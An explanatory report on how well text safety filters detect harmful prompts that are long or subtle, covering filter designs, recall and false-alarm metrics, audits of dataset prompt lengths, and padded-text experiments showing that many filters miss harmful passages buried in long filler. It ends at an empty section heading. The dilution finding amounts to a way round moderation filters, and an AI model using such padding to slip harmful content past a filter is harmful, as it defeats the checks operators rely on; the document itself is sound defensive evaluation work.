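# Do text safety filters trained on short examples catch longer and subtler harmful prompts?

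## What text safety filters are and what it means for them to generalise

A text safety filter is a model that labels text as harmful or harmless. It is separate from the model that answers the user. An operator can use the label to block a request, withhold an answer or pass the case to a human reviewer. These filters are also called guardrails, safeguards or moderation models.

Developers train most filters on labelled examples, and a filter generalises when it keeps working on text unlike those examples. New text can differ from the examples in length or in how openly it shows harm. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) write in *LongGuard* that developers train and test filters almost entirely on short text, while the texts that filters have to check are getting longer, partly because some attackers use long prompts and some models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Subtle harm, which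 papers often call implicit harm, is harm that a reader has to infer from meaning or context because no explicit word or request shows it.

### Where a filter sits

In a chat system, a filter can read the user's prompt before the main model sees it, or read the main model's response before the user sees it. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) treated these as two tasks, reasoning that users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it. Their filter, from Meta, uses the same weights for both tasks and changes only the wording of its instructions.

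The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that filters and datasets disagree more about how to label prompts than how to label responses. The team guesses that some dataset builders let borderline prompts through because they trust the main model to answer safely, while others want to block them before they reach it. So letting the same prompt through can count as a miss on one benchmark and as correct on another.

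With an image generator, a text filter can check only the prompt, because the output is a picture. Checking the picture requires an image classifier, which has its own problems.

Some filters look for manipulation instead of harm. *AprielGuard* (2025), from the software company ServiceNow, treats the two separately. For example, an instruction to ignore all earlier text and say hello is manipulative but harmless, while a plain request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but not manipulative. A filter's detection rate for one is therefore a poor guide to its detection rate for the other.

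### How the four kinds of filter reach a verdict

The smallest filters are encoder classifiers. An encoder is a language model that turns text into a list of numbers instead of generating text, and a final layer converts those numbers into a score. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which looks for manipulation, has 86 million parameters and a window of 512 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. Text beyond the window has no effect on the score unless someone splits the input. When *AprielGuard*'s developers tested this encoder, they cut long inputs into overlapping pieces, scored each one and kept the highest score. An encoder can also compare a new prompt with a bank of labelled examples and classify the prompt by the nearest ones. One such encoder, in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026), cuts off both the examples and the new prompt at 256 tokens,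 so a harmful sentence that starts at token 300 has no effect on the result.

Guard models are much larger. Developers make one by fine-tuning a general language model, that is, training it further, on labelled harmful and harmless text. Llama Guard is the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompt–response pairs. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. Its output begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and a list of the violated categories follows "unsafe". Each of those words is a single token, so Inan and colleagues could also score text by the probability that the model gives to "unsafe" as its first token.

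*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter of the same name, trained on 86,759 items. The filter judges whether a prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Its training set includes harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, because a filter that reacts to single words will wrongly flag questions like "How to kill a Python process?".

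Qwen3Guard comes in two designs. One generates its verdict as text, as Llama Guard does. The other adds small classification layers to the language model, which compute a probability for each label from the model's internal state. It classifies a prompt at the last token. For a response, it scores each token as the main model produces it and flags the text once it scores two tokens in a row as harmful. Both designs have a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can treat as harmful (strict mode) or harmless (loose mode).

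Unlike a filter that outputs a score, a filter that gives its verdict in words may write something that isn't a verdict. Chen and colleagues ran 15 filter configurations on inputs of up to 32,768 words. At that length, four of them produced unreadable output in 6.5% to 39.7% of cases. The team counted each unreadable output as a miss if the text was harmful and a false alarm if it was harmless. An operator who blocks every text that gets an unreadable verdict would stop those harmful texts, so any comparison between two papers needs to account for how each handled such outputs.

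A third approach gives a language model a written policy and asks it to apply that policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that read the policy and the text together, write out their reasoning and end with a label. The operator can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. This approach overlaps with guard models, since Llama Guard also takes its categories as input. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. For its own internal version, OpenAI therefore uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content to check this way. In such a setup, the reasoning model never checks harmful content that the smaller classifiers miss.

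Probes do without the text. As a language model processes a prompt it computes thousands of numbers at each token, its activations, and a probe is a small classifier that reads those. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives the simplest form:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ is a list of learned weights, $b$ is a learned constant, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The same work then smooths the result over neighbouring tokens, because otherwise one token with an extreme value could cause an entire text to be flagged.

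Probes need little extra compute when they read the model that is already answering the user, because that model computes the activations anyway (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). The probes in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, under 0.2% of the size of the Llama model they read. A probe's performance also depends on where it reads. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to classify the input, and read the activations there. On data unlike the training set, this improved a probe's ranking of harmful above harmless inputs by up to about 4 points out of 100.

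### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose a tester gives a filter 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The counts here are invented.

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Judging a filter requires both rates, because a filter that flags every prompt has perfect recall but also flags every harmless prompt.

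Most filters give each text a score and flag those that score above a threshold the operator picks. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false alarms. Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes act like two thresholds on a model with the same weights. On 256-word texts, Chen and colleagues measured 88% recall and 15% false alarms for the 8-billion-parameter written-verdict version in strict mode, compared with 57% recall and 4% false alarms in loose mode.

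Many papers report F1 instead. It combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful (80 of 125 in the table, or 64%):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

That gives 71% for the table. F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. If the tester used 9,000 harmless prompts instead of 900 and the filter's error rates stayed the same, F1 would drop to 25%. SimpleSafetyTests, a benchmark of 100 harmful prompts, raises F1 instead, because there are no harmless prompts to flag by mistake and precision is therefore always 100%. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists an F1 of 83.7% on this benchmark for Google's ShieldGemma-9B, but its detection rate was only 72%, with 72 prompts caught and 28 missed.

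AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2, three of the four harmful-harmless pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score leaves AUROC at 0.75 because the order is the same, but a filter with a threshold of 0.5 goes from catching both harmful prompts to catching neither. If all scores are lower on long inputs, AUROC among those inputs can still be high while the deployed filter lets everything through.

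*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy, the share of all prompts it labelled correctly, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, against 10 of the new ones, so the different mix could explain part of the fall, but not all of it. Even if the filter labelled every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught about 85% of the harmful ones, while it caught at most 36% of the harmful new prompts. The last two figures are rough because Young's table of sources has a discrepancy of 100 harmless prompts. The cause of the remaining gap is unclear. The new prompts were unfamiliar, many put their requests in a business or research setting, and Young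 suspects that some filters had trained on the public prompts. The comparison also did not control for length.

### Words and tokens

Some papers measure length in words and others in tokens. A token may be a whole short word or a piece of a longer one. English prose uses roughly four tokens for every three words. The ratio varies between models, and code and many other languages need more tokens. At four tokens per three words, a 512-token window holds about 380 words and a 256-token window about 190.

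"Long" is just as ambiguous. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* uses it for prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words. Chen and colleagues measure length in words, and their longest inputs are around 44,000 tokens. Two papers can therefore both report that a filter handles long prompts when their inputs differ in length by a factor of more than forty. Guard models complicate the comparison because the policy and instructions also take up part of the context window.

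### Three claims, and a fourth about cause

The worry about short training examples bundles together several claims that can be true or false separately.

- The data claim: the collections that developers use to train and test filters hold mostly short texts.
- The length claim: filters miss more when inputs are long, with the kind of harm held fixed.
- The subtlety claim: filters miss more when harm is subtle, with length held fixed.

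A filter trained only on single sentences could still catch a harmful sentence on page thirty of a prompt, in which case the data claim would hold but the length claim would fail. A filter could also handle long prompts well but be very poor at detecting subtle harm in prompts of ten words.

The causal claim, that short training examples produce the misses, needs more evidence than the other three claims combined, because misses can have other causes. An encoder with a 512-token window will miss harm on page thirty whatever its training data. A guard model may stop following its output format. The harmful passage may also become too small a part of the input to change the verdict, which is the explanation Chen and colleagues favour for the filters they tested. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones, as the causal claim predicts.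 The direct test is to train the same filter twice, once on short examples and once on mixed lengths, with everything else equal, and compare the two on long inputs.

Length and subtlety together give four cases. The descriptions below paraphrase the sort of prompt that belongs in each.

| | Explicit harm | Subtle harm |
|---|---|---|
| Short | One line asks for help reading an ex-partner's private messages. | One line asks how to tell which evenings a particular neighbour walks home alone. |
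| Long | A forty-page tenancy file contains one sentence asking for help reading an ex-partner's private messages. | A long, friendly conversation about moving house gradually shows that the writer is looking for someone who moved away to avoid them. |

A tester who compares the top left cell with the bottom right changes two things at once and cannot tell which one caused the misses. It is easier to test the change down the left column. The tester adds harmless filler around a short labelled prompt to make a padded prompt, and knows exactly what fraction of the words is harmful. That fraction is harder to measure in the bottom right cell. The house-moving conversation may have no harmful passage to measure, because every message in it would pass on its own.

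## Measuring how long the prompts in safety datasets are

Of the claims about short training examples, the one about the data is the easiest to check because it only requires counting words. But the result depends on which prompts you count and how you average them. One published table of test sets can correctly yield an average prompt length of 65, 85 or 152 words.

### The audit, step by step

A tester can measure prompt length in words or tokens, and both are worth recording. Word counts suit comparisons between datasets because they don't depend on any model. Token counts, made with the filter's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), show whether a prompt fits in the filter's context window.

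The tester also has to decide what counts as one text. If a filter rereads the whole conversation at every turn, its input keeps growing. Suppose a user sends 50-word messages and gets 200-word replies. When the user's tenth message arrives, the filter reads 2,300 words, although no single message is longer than 200.

Next, the tester removes duplicates. If a dataset holds 500 copies of one 400-word template, each with a different request in it, that template can dominate the average length. Exact copies are easy to find, but finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity and a cut-off, and developers choose different ones. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for finance, medicine and law. Its developers used an encoder to turn each text into a list of numbers, and dropped texts whose similarity to another exceeded 0.9, where 1 means identical. *AprielGuard*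 set that cut-off at 0.7, and also dropped a text if its wording overlapped with an existing one by more than 0.9 on a similar scale. An encoder that reads only the first 512 tokens will treat two long documents with the same opening as copies, so the tester should compare the full wording of long texts.

Safety datasets also share prompts. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues note in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) that two widely used safety datasets, BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, both include prompts from HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic collection. Choi and colleagues sampled HH-RLHF and Aegis 2.0 for their own training set. Anyone who combines these datasets may count some prompts two or three times.

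WildGuardMix, the data behind WildGuard, and WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, overlap in a similar way. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that both draw on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. To check whether this had inflated its own results, the team kept only 412 WildJailbreak prompts that had under 7% word-pair overlap with WildGuardMix's training data and used types of attack that WildGuardMix lacks. The filter's score fell only modestly. A length audit can use the same measure to drop prompts with high overlap.

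The tester then separates harmful from harmless prompts, because a single average may not show how long the harmful ones are. In the version of ToxicChat that Chen and colleagues used, prompts average 28.2 words, but only 7% of them (362) are harmful. Those could average 100 words without changing the overall figure if the harmless ones averaged about 23. Chen and colleagues don't give lengths by label for any of their datasets.

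Harmful prompts then need to be split further into plain requests and requests wrapped in jailbreak text, which is meant to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. *Do Anything Now* (2023) found that jailbreak prompts circulating online averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as long as regular prompts. A dataset full of jailbreaks can therefore have a high average prompt length even if every request in it is one sentence. A filter might also do well on that dataset by recognising the jailbreak text, so a good score would be weak evidence that it catches harmful content in long documents written in ordinary prose.

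Measuring prompt length could matter a lot for datasets such as JailbreakBench. Chen and colleagues report that its prompts average 12.9 words when filters judge the prompt alone, and 79.7 words when filters judge a prompt together with a response. For HarmBench, the averages are 64.8 and 160.2 words. The paper doesn't explain the differences. The second set in each case may include jailbreak versions of the prompts, which a tester could check by reading a few dozen of them.

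Finally, the tester reports the median, the 90th percentile and the maximum alongside the mean. Nine prompts of 10 words and one of 1,000 words have a mean length of 109 words, which isn't close to the length of any of them, and a median of 10. The median gives the length of a typical prompt, and nine in ten prompts are no longer than the 90th percentile. The maximum shows whether the dataset includes any long prompts, though a single stray document can raise it.

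Even the mean and median together can mislead. The padded texts that Chen and colleagues built are split equally among eight lengths, which double from 256 words to 32,768. Their mean is 8,160 words and their median is 3,072, but no text has either length. The 90th percentile and the maximum are both 32,768, because an eighth of the texts are that long. For a dataset like this, a count of texts in each length bin is more useful than any summary figure.

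### Average lengths in fifteen test sets

Chen and colleagues took their texts from 17 public benchmarks. Fifteen of these contain prompts for filters to judge without a response, and the paper's appendix gives the average prompt length in each.

| Test set | Prompts | Labelled harmful | Average words per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 446 | 44% | 8.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 100% | 11.4 |
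| JailbreakBench | 200 | 50% | 12.9 |
| OR-Bench | 1,974 | 33% | 17.0 |
| StrongReject | 313 | 100% | 25.9 |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | 7% | 28.2 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 1,964 | 54% | 44.9 |
| HarmBench | 320 | 100% | 64.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | 44% | 75.4 |
| SaladBench | 26,318 | 100% | 94.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,680 | 31% | 111.0 |
| AirBench | 5,694 | 100% | 120.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 90% | 120.6 |
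| Aegis | 1,199 | 53% | 130.9 |
| S-Eval | 110,000 | 100% | 182.1 |

S-Eval has the longest average prompt, at 182 words, or roughly 240 tokens. Even a filter that reads only 256 tokens could read all of a prompt that long. Some prompts must be longer than their dataset's average, but the table doesn't show how many or by how much, because it includes no medians or maximums for these sets.

Combining the fifteen averages into one requires a choice of weights. The simplest method is to take the median of the averages, which is 64.8 words (HarmBench). This measures how long prompts are in a typical public test set, regardless of how many prompts each dataset contains.

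The second method averages over prompts instead of datasets:

$$\bar{m} = \frac{\sum_i n_i m_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of prompts in dataset $i$ and $m_i$ is their average length. The fifteen datasets hold 159,200 prompts, with a weighted average length of about 152 words. This is the expected length of a prompt drawn at random from all the datasets combined, so it is the right figure for someone who plans to run a filter on all of them. S-Eval contains 110,000 of the prompts, or 69%, and because its prompts are also the longest, it contains 83% of the words.

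Without S-Eval, the average falls to about 85 words. This figure is no more neutral than the others, because SaladBench makes up just over half of the remaining prompts. Leaving out SaladBench too lowers the average to about 75 words.

For the results of Chen and colleagues' own experiment, a better figure than any of these is an average that gives all fifteen datasets equal weight. They drew up to 50 texts from each dataset for every combination of label and target length, and the 6,000 harmful prompts in their benchmark work out at 400 per dataset, so a small dataset counts as much as S-Eval. The equal-weight average is about 70 words, assuming that harmful prompts are about as long as the other prompts in their dataset.

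The prompts are short whichever method the tester picks. The choice of method matters more when comparing two collections, or the same collection over time. For example, adding S-Eval to the other fourteen datasets would raise the average over prompts by almost 80%, although the prompts in those fourteen would stay the same length.

### What developers publish about training data

Chen and colleagues' table can't establish their claim that developers train filters almost entirely on short text, because its rows appear to be evaluation data. *PolicyMem* (2026) lists test splits of 3,021 items for BeaverTails and 1,709 for WildGuardMix, and the table gives exactly the same numbers of prompt–response pairs. For Aegis 2.0, the table gives 1,964 prompts, which matches the test split of about 1,960 in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*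 (2025). A dataset's builders may have chosen its training and test splits differently, although the two are often similar.

Lengths for the training data are much harder to find. The best figures are for BeaverTails. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample of 8,000 BeaverTails prompts, which can't have come from the test split alone because that has only 3,021 items. The prompts had a mean length of 16 tokens, a median of 12 and a maximum of 139, or about 100 words. The mean is consistent with the 13.1 words that Chen and colleagues report for the test split, which is some evidence that the BeaverTails splits are similar in length.

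The table below summarizes what is known about example lengths in six training datasets. A figure may still exist for entries marked "None found".

| Training data | Examples | Information on length |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26,643 in its smaller version | Sample of 8,000 prompts: mean 16 tokens, median 12, maximum 139 |
| WildGuardMix | 86,759 | None found for training prompts; test prompts average 75.4 words |
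| Aegis 2.0 | About 30,000 | None found for training prompts; test prompts average 44.9 words |
| ExpGuard | 56,653 | New harmful prompts are two sentences long, or ideally under 20 words |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 384,233 | Training window of 2,408 tokens; no distribution |
| AprielGuard | 327,714 | Sequences of up to 32,000 tokens; no mean or median found |

For ExpGuard, Choi and colleagues had a language model write short and long versions of harmful prompts for each technical term, but the "long" versions were only two sentences. The training set also contains real conversations and prompts from older datasets, which may be longer.

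Nandwana and colleagues built Roblox Guard 1.0, a filter for the gaming platform Roblox. Its training data combines the Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails datasets with about 174,000 examples written by language models. Each training example, including the policy and instructions, must fit in a window of 2,408 tokens, or roughly 1,800 words.

AprielGuard is an exception to the claim that filters train only on short text. Its training data includes sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, and about half of its examples are conversations. But 32,000 tokens is only the maximum, so we would need the distribution of lengths to tell how much the filter was trained on long inputs.

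A training sequence can also be much longer than its prompt, since it may include a response and the filter's written reasoning. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained guard models on WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 with reasoning that averaged about 300 tokens, around three times the length of an average prompt in WildGuardMix's test split. In the same split, the prompt and response together average about 347 words, compared with 75 for the prompt alone. To interpret a filter's training sequence length, readers therefore need to know how much of each sequence was the text under review.

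The claim that safety datasets contain mostly short examples is well supported for public test prompts and for BeaverTails. It is plausible for WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, where the evidence comes from the test splits. It remains a guess for commercial filters with private training data. Developers could settle most of this uncertainty by publishing the median, 90th percentile and maximum length of their training texts, separately for harmful and harmless examples.

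### Comparing datasets with what people send

Whether a dataset's prompts are too short depends on what the filter will have to read. One comparison is ToxicChat, which Nandwana and colleagues describe as real prompts from public chatbot demos. Its prompts average 28 words, well within the range of the other test sets. But ToxicChat dates from 2023, and people trying a demo have little reason to paste in long documents such as contracts. The regular prompts in *Do Anything Now*, from the same year, are about 370 tokens, or 280 words, which is ten times as long. So even within one year, prompt length depended heavily on where researchers collected the prompts.

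More recent papers report longer inputs, but their figures don't measure everyday use. Hughes and colleagues compiled 8,000 multi-turn conversations with a mean length of 2,809 tokens, a median of 2,097 and a maximum of 20,709. That median is about 175 times the one they found for BeaverTails. Only the harmless half are real conversations, taken from WildChat. The harmful half comes from a dataset of staged attacks, and the researchers chose the equal split. Nandwana and colleagues timed their filter on what they call a typical input of 770 tokens. That number includes the policy and instructions, and they don't say how they arrived at it.

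None of these figures measures how long ordinary prompts were in 2025 or 2026, so they can't show how much shorter the test prompts are. A general survey would be of limited help in judging a particular filter anyway, because a customer service bot and a contract review tool receive very different texts. The relevant comparison is between the test sets and the operator's own traffic.

An operator can make that comparison without keeping anyone's messages. The system counts the words and tokens in each input as the filter reads it, including any earlier turns and attached documents, and then discards the text. After a few weeks, the operator calculates the share of inputs that are longer than the test set's 90th percentile. Suppose that percentile is 200 words and 35% of real inputs exceed it. Then more than a third of the inputs the filter reads are longer than almost all the texts used to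 measure its published recall. The operator should also calculate the share of inputs that exceed the filter's window.

These counts cover all traffic, most of which is harmless, and harmful inputs could be longer or shorter than the rest. To find out, the operator needs a labelled sample, which should include inputs that the current filter did not flag. If the filter misses long harmful texts, a sample of only flagged inputs will make harmful texts look shorter than they are.

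### Checking whether length predicts the label

A dataset with many long prompts can still give a misleading result if most of those prompts have the same label, because a filter could then score well partly by responding to length. Some filters do respond to length. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) reports that one manipulation filter's flag rate on contract excerpts fell by 37 percentage points between 64 and 96 tokens.

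The check treats word count as a filter's score and calculates its AUROC, which is the share of harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt is longer, with ties counting as half. Suppose four harmful prompts have 9, 14, 60 and 200 words, and four harmless ones have 8, 12, 15 and 30. The harmful prompt is longer in 11 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.69. A value near 0.5 means that longer prompts are no more likely to be harmful. A value well below 0.5 is as much of a problem as one well above it, because it means that short prompts tend to be the harmful ones.

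Small datasets stray from 0.5 by chance. If length and label are unrelated and ties are few, the standard error of the AUROC is approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1 + n_0 + 1}{12\, n_1 n_0}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. For JailbreakBench, with 100 of each, this is 0.041. Anything between about 0.42 and 0.58 is therefore compatible with no relationship at all. WildGuardTest has 754 harmful and 945 harmless prompts, which narrows the range to about 0.47 to 0.53.

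AUROC also misses patterns that aren't a steady rise or fall. If the harmful prompts are a mix of one-line requests and very long jailbreaks, and the harmless ones fall in between, the AUROC may be exactly 0.5 even though length predicts the label. So the tester should also sort the prompts into length bins and check what percentage of each bin is harmful. The tester could also train a simple classifier on word count alone and test it on new prompts. If that classifier gets 80% right on a balanced dataset, a filter that gets 85% right on the same dataset is only five points better than a guess based on length.

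Testers have to run the check within each dataset, because pooling can create a link between length and harmfulness that none of the individual datasets has. Even if harmful and harmless prompts were equally long within each of the fifteen test sets above, the pooled harmful prompts would average about 159 words and the harmless ones about 49. This difference arises because S-Eval, which has the longest prompts, contains only harmful ones, while nearly half of the harmless prompts come from ToxicChat. Six of the fifteen sets contain no harmless prompts, so the check isn't possible for those sets until the tester adds some.

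Training sets can have the same problem in the opposite direction. In AprielGuard's training data, 51% of the standalone prompts but only 29% of the conversations are unsafe. If the conversations tend to be longer, which seems likely, long inputs in this data are safe more often than short ones. These figures don't show whether the filter learned to associate length with safety, and the mix may well be realistic, but a developer would want to know about the imbalance before attributing missed long prompts to another cause.

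A related check groups a filter's errors by prompt length. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) did this for jailbreak prompts, to find out whether the filters struggled with the jailbreaks themselves or only with their length. It measured calibration error, the gap between how confident a filter is and how often it is right, in three length ranges, and concluded that the errors were similar across them. That is a fair reading for the first Llama Guard, whose error was 68% for the shortest prompts, 77% for the middle range and 66% for the longest. It is harder to accept for Llama Guard 3, whose error fell from 50% to 33% as prompts got longer. The table gives no unit for length, so "500 or more" could mean characters, tokens or words. Because all the prompts were jailbreaks, the result also doesn't show whether length predicts the harmful label.

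When the check finds a relationship, the simplest remedy is to match the lengths. Within each length bin, the tester keeps equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, discards the surplus at random and runs the filter again. This removes data, especially from the longest bins, which may contain many harmful prompts and hardly any harmless ones. There, the tester has to find or write harmless texts of the same length, and ideally of the same kind, since a long jailbreak and a long encyclopedia article differ in many ways besides their label.

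## Testing what happens when only the length changes

Most public datasets have too few long prompts to compare a filter's recall across lengths. Testers can make them by padding the same harmful passage with different amounts of filler. If a filter flags the short version and misses the long one, the added text caused the miss. Chen and colleagues built 30,400 texts this way, and their design is a good template for smaller tests.

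### Building padded texts

For each length, Chen and colleagues drew 1,100 harmful and 800 harmless labelled passages from their 17 datasets. About a third of the harmful passages are model responses, so the combined results aren't only about prompts. The harmless passages give the false alarm rate at each length.

The tester then needs harmless filler, because one harmful paragraph in it would make a "harmless" label wrong. The team sampled 500,000 English Wikipedia articles, joined neighbouring sentences into pieces of up to 2,048 characters, and ran several filters on every piece, once as a prompt and once as a response. They dropped every piece that any filter flagged in either role.

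The team screened the filler with some of the filters it later tested, so the filler contained only text that those filters had already passed. Real documents include passages that a filter would wrongly flag, such as encyclopedia articles about weapons. The false alarm rates in this test are probably lower than they would be on ordinary documents of the same length. A tester can avoid this problem by screening with a filter that isn't in the test and then reading a sample of the filler.

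The test uses eight text lengths, doubling from 256 words to 32,768. The passage goes at one of five positions, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the filler before it. For example, a 40-word passage in a 4,096-word text leaves 4,056 words of filler. At the 25% position, 1,014 of those words come before the passage and 3,042 after it.

Each passage appears in two texts that differ only in their filler. One uses random pieces of Wikipedia, and the other uses the pieces closest in meaning to the passage, as measured by an encoder.

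The team appears to have drawn passages separately for each length, so the 256-word and 32,768-word texts don't contain all the same passages. With 1,100 harmful passages per length, chance differences between the draws should be only a point or two. They would be larger with 50 passages, so a tester with that few should put the same 50 at every length.

### Harmful share

Padding changes the length of a text and also how much of it is harmful. The harmful share is

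$$s = \frac{w_{\text{harmful}}}{w_{\text{total}}}$$

where $w_{\text{harmful}}$ is the number of words in the harmful passage and $w_{\text{total}}$ is the number of words in the whole text. A 40-word passage makes up 15.6% of a 256-word text, 1% of a 4,096-word text and 0.12% of a 32,768-word text. In the longest text, only about one word in 800 is harmful.

The share of the text that the harmful passage fills also depends on the passage's length. A 182-word prompt, the average length in S-Eval, would fill 71% of a 256-word text. Two tests can therefore both report recall at 256 words even though their texts contain very different amounts of filler.

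In this benchmark, the average harmful prompt has about 70 words, or 27% of the shortest texts, which are 256 words long. Those texts are mostly filler, so recall at that length doesn't measure the filter's recall on the prompts alone. To measure the full effect of padding, a tester should also run the filter on the prompts without filler.

### Recall in fifteen filter configurations

The team ran 13 filters, two of them in both a strict and a loose mode, for a total of 15 configurations. The table gives percentages, rounded to whole numbers, at three of the eight lengths.

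| Filter | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 4,096 | Recall, 32,768 | False alarms, 256 | False alarms, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86 | 14 | 0 | 16 | 43 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 84 | 81 | 69 | 19 | 20 |
| NemotronGuardV2 | 64 | 17 | 25 | 8 | 15 |
| NemotronGuardV3 | 78 | 37 | 17 | 14 | 46 |
| NemotronReasoning | 77 | 24 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 | 26 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
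| ShieldGemma | 41 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| PolyGuard | 92 | 87 | 50 | 33 | 22 |
| GuardReasoner | 88 | 63 | 45 | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3Guard, written verdict, strict | 88 | 80 | 33 | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard, written verdict, loose | 57 | 39 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3Guard, added layers, strict | 85 | 69 | 18 | 22 | 5 |
| Qwen3Guard, added layers, loose | 51 | 34 | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 83 | 70 | 32 | 11 | 5 |
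| Average | 73 | 44 | 23 | 13 | 12 |

Average recall fell from 73.1% to 23.0%, or about 7 percentage points each time the length doubled, with no sudden drop at any one length. Recall for individual filters declined much less evenly. WildGuard caught 76% at 1,024 words and 14% at 4,096, while PolyGuard lost only 5 points up to 4,096 words and then another 37 by 32,768. A test at a single length could make either filter look much better or worse than it is at other lengths.

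Testing filters only on short texts could lead someone to choose one that performs much worse on long texts. At 256 words, WildGuard flagged 86.4% of harmful texts and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 83.7%. At 32,768 words, WildGuard flagged 2 of 2,200 harmful texts (0.1%), while gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 1,516 (68.9%).

The cause of this difference is unclear. The two filters have different base models and sizes, and gpt-oss-safeguard produces written reasoning before its verdict. Written reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning also produce it, and their recall fell by 44 and 63 points.

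Chen and colleagues describe the fall in recall as monotonic, meaning that it never reverses. This is true of the average at the lengths they report, but not of every filter. NemotronGuardV2 dropped from 64% to 17% by 4,096 words and then rose to 25%. NemotronGuardV3 and Llama Guard 4 also rose slightly between the two longest lengths, but those rises are small enough to be chance.

The average false alarm rate hardly changed, going from 13.3% to 12.0%. (The paper's text gives this 1.3-point change in the wrong direction, but the figures for the individual filters make the direction clear.) False alarms rose in four configurations, mostly because of unreadable outputs, and fell in the other eleven by about 8 points on average. Those eleven therefore flagged fewer long texts, both harmful and harmless.

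The written-verdict Qwen3Guard was worse at telling harmful texts from harmless ones when the texts were long. On 256-word texts, its loose mode caught 56.5% of harmful texts with 3.6% false alarms. On 32,768-word texts, its strict mode, which is more sensitive, caught only 33.5% with 4.8% false alarms. This suggests that the loss of recall isn't just a downward shift in the filter's scores, which a lower threshold could correct.

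### Outputs that nobody can read as a verdict

WildGuard's recall was 0.1% partly because the team scored unreadable outputs as errors. Its output was unreadable for 1,509 of the 3,800 longest texts, so a reader might expect a system that blocks such texts to catch far more harmful ones than the 0.1% suggests.

The published figures let us estimate the effect of blocking every text for which WildGuard gave an unreadable output. WildGuard had 689 false alarms on harmless texts. Even if all of these were unreadable outputs, the remaining 820 unreadable outputs must have come from harmful texts, and blocking those texts would raise recall to at least 37%. The filter almost never gave a readable "harmful" verdict at this length, so nearly all the false alarms probably were unreadable outputs. Recall would then be about 37% and the false alarm rate 43%, so the system would block a larger share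 of harmless texts than of harmful ones.

The rule has a different effect on gpt-oss-safeguard, which produced 247 unreadable outputs at the same length. If they all came from harmful texts, blocking them would raise the model's recall from 69% to 80%, close to the 84% it had at 256 words. So up to 11 points of its 15-point fall could come from a formatting problem, which may be easier to fix than a failure to detect harm.

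Unreadable outputs might also explain NemotronGuardV2's partial recovery. Between 4,096 and 32,768 words, its recall rose while its false alarms fell from 19% to 15%. Both would happen if the filter produced fewer unreadable outputs at the longest length. The paper gives the unreadable share only for 32,768 words, so this is a guess. A tester should count unreadable outputs separately for each length and label.

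### Filling the text with copies of the harmful passage

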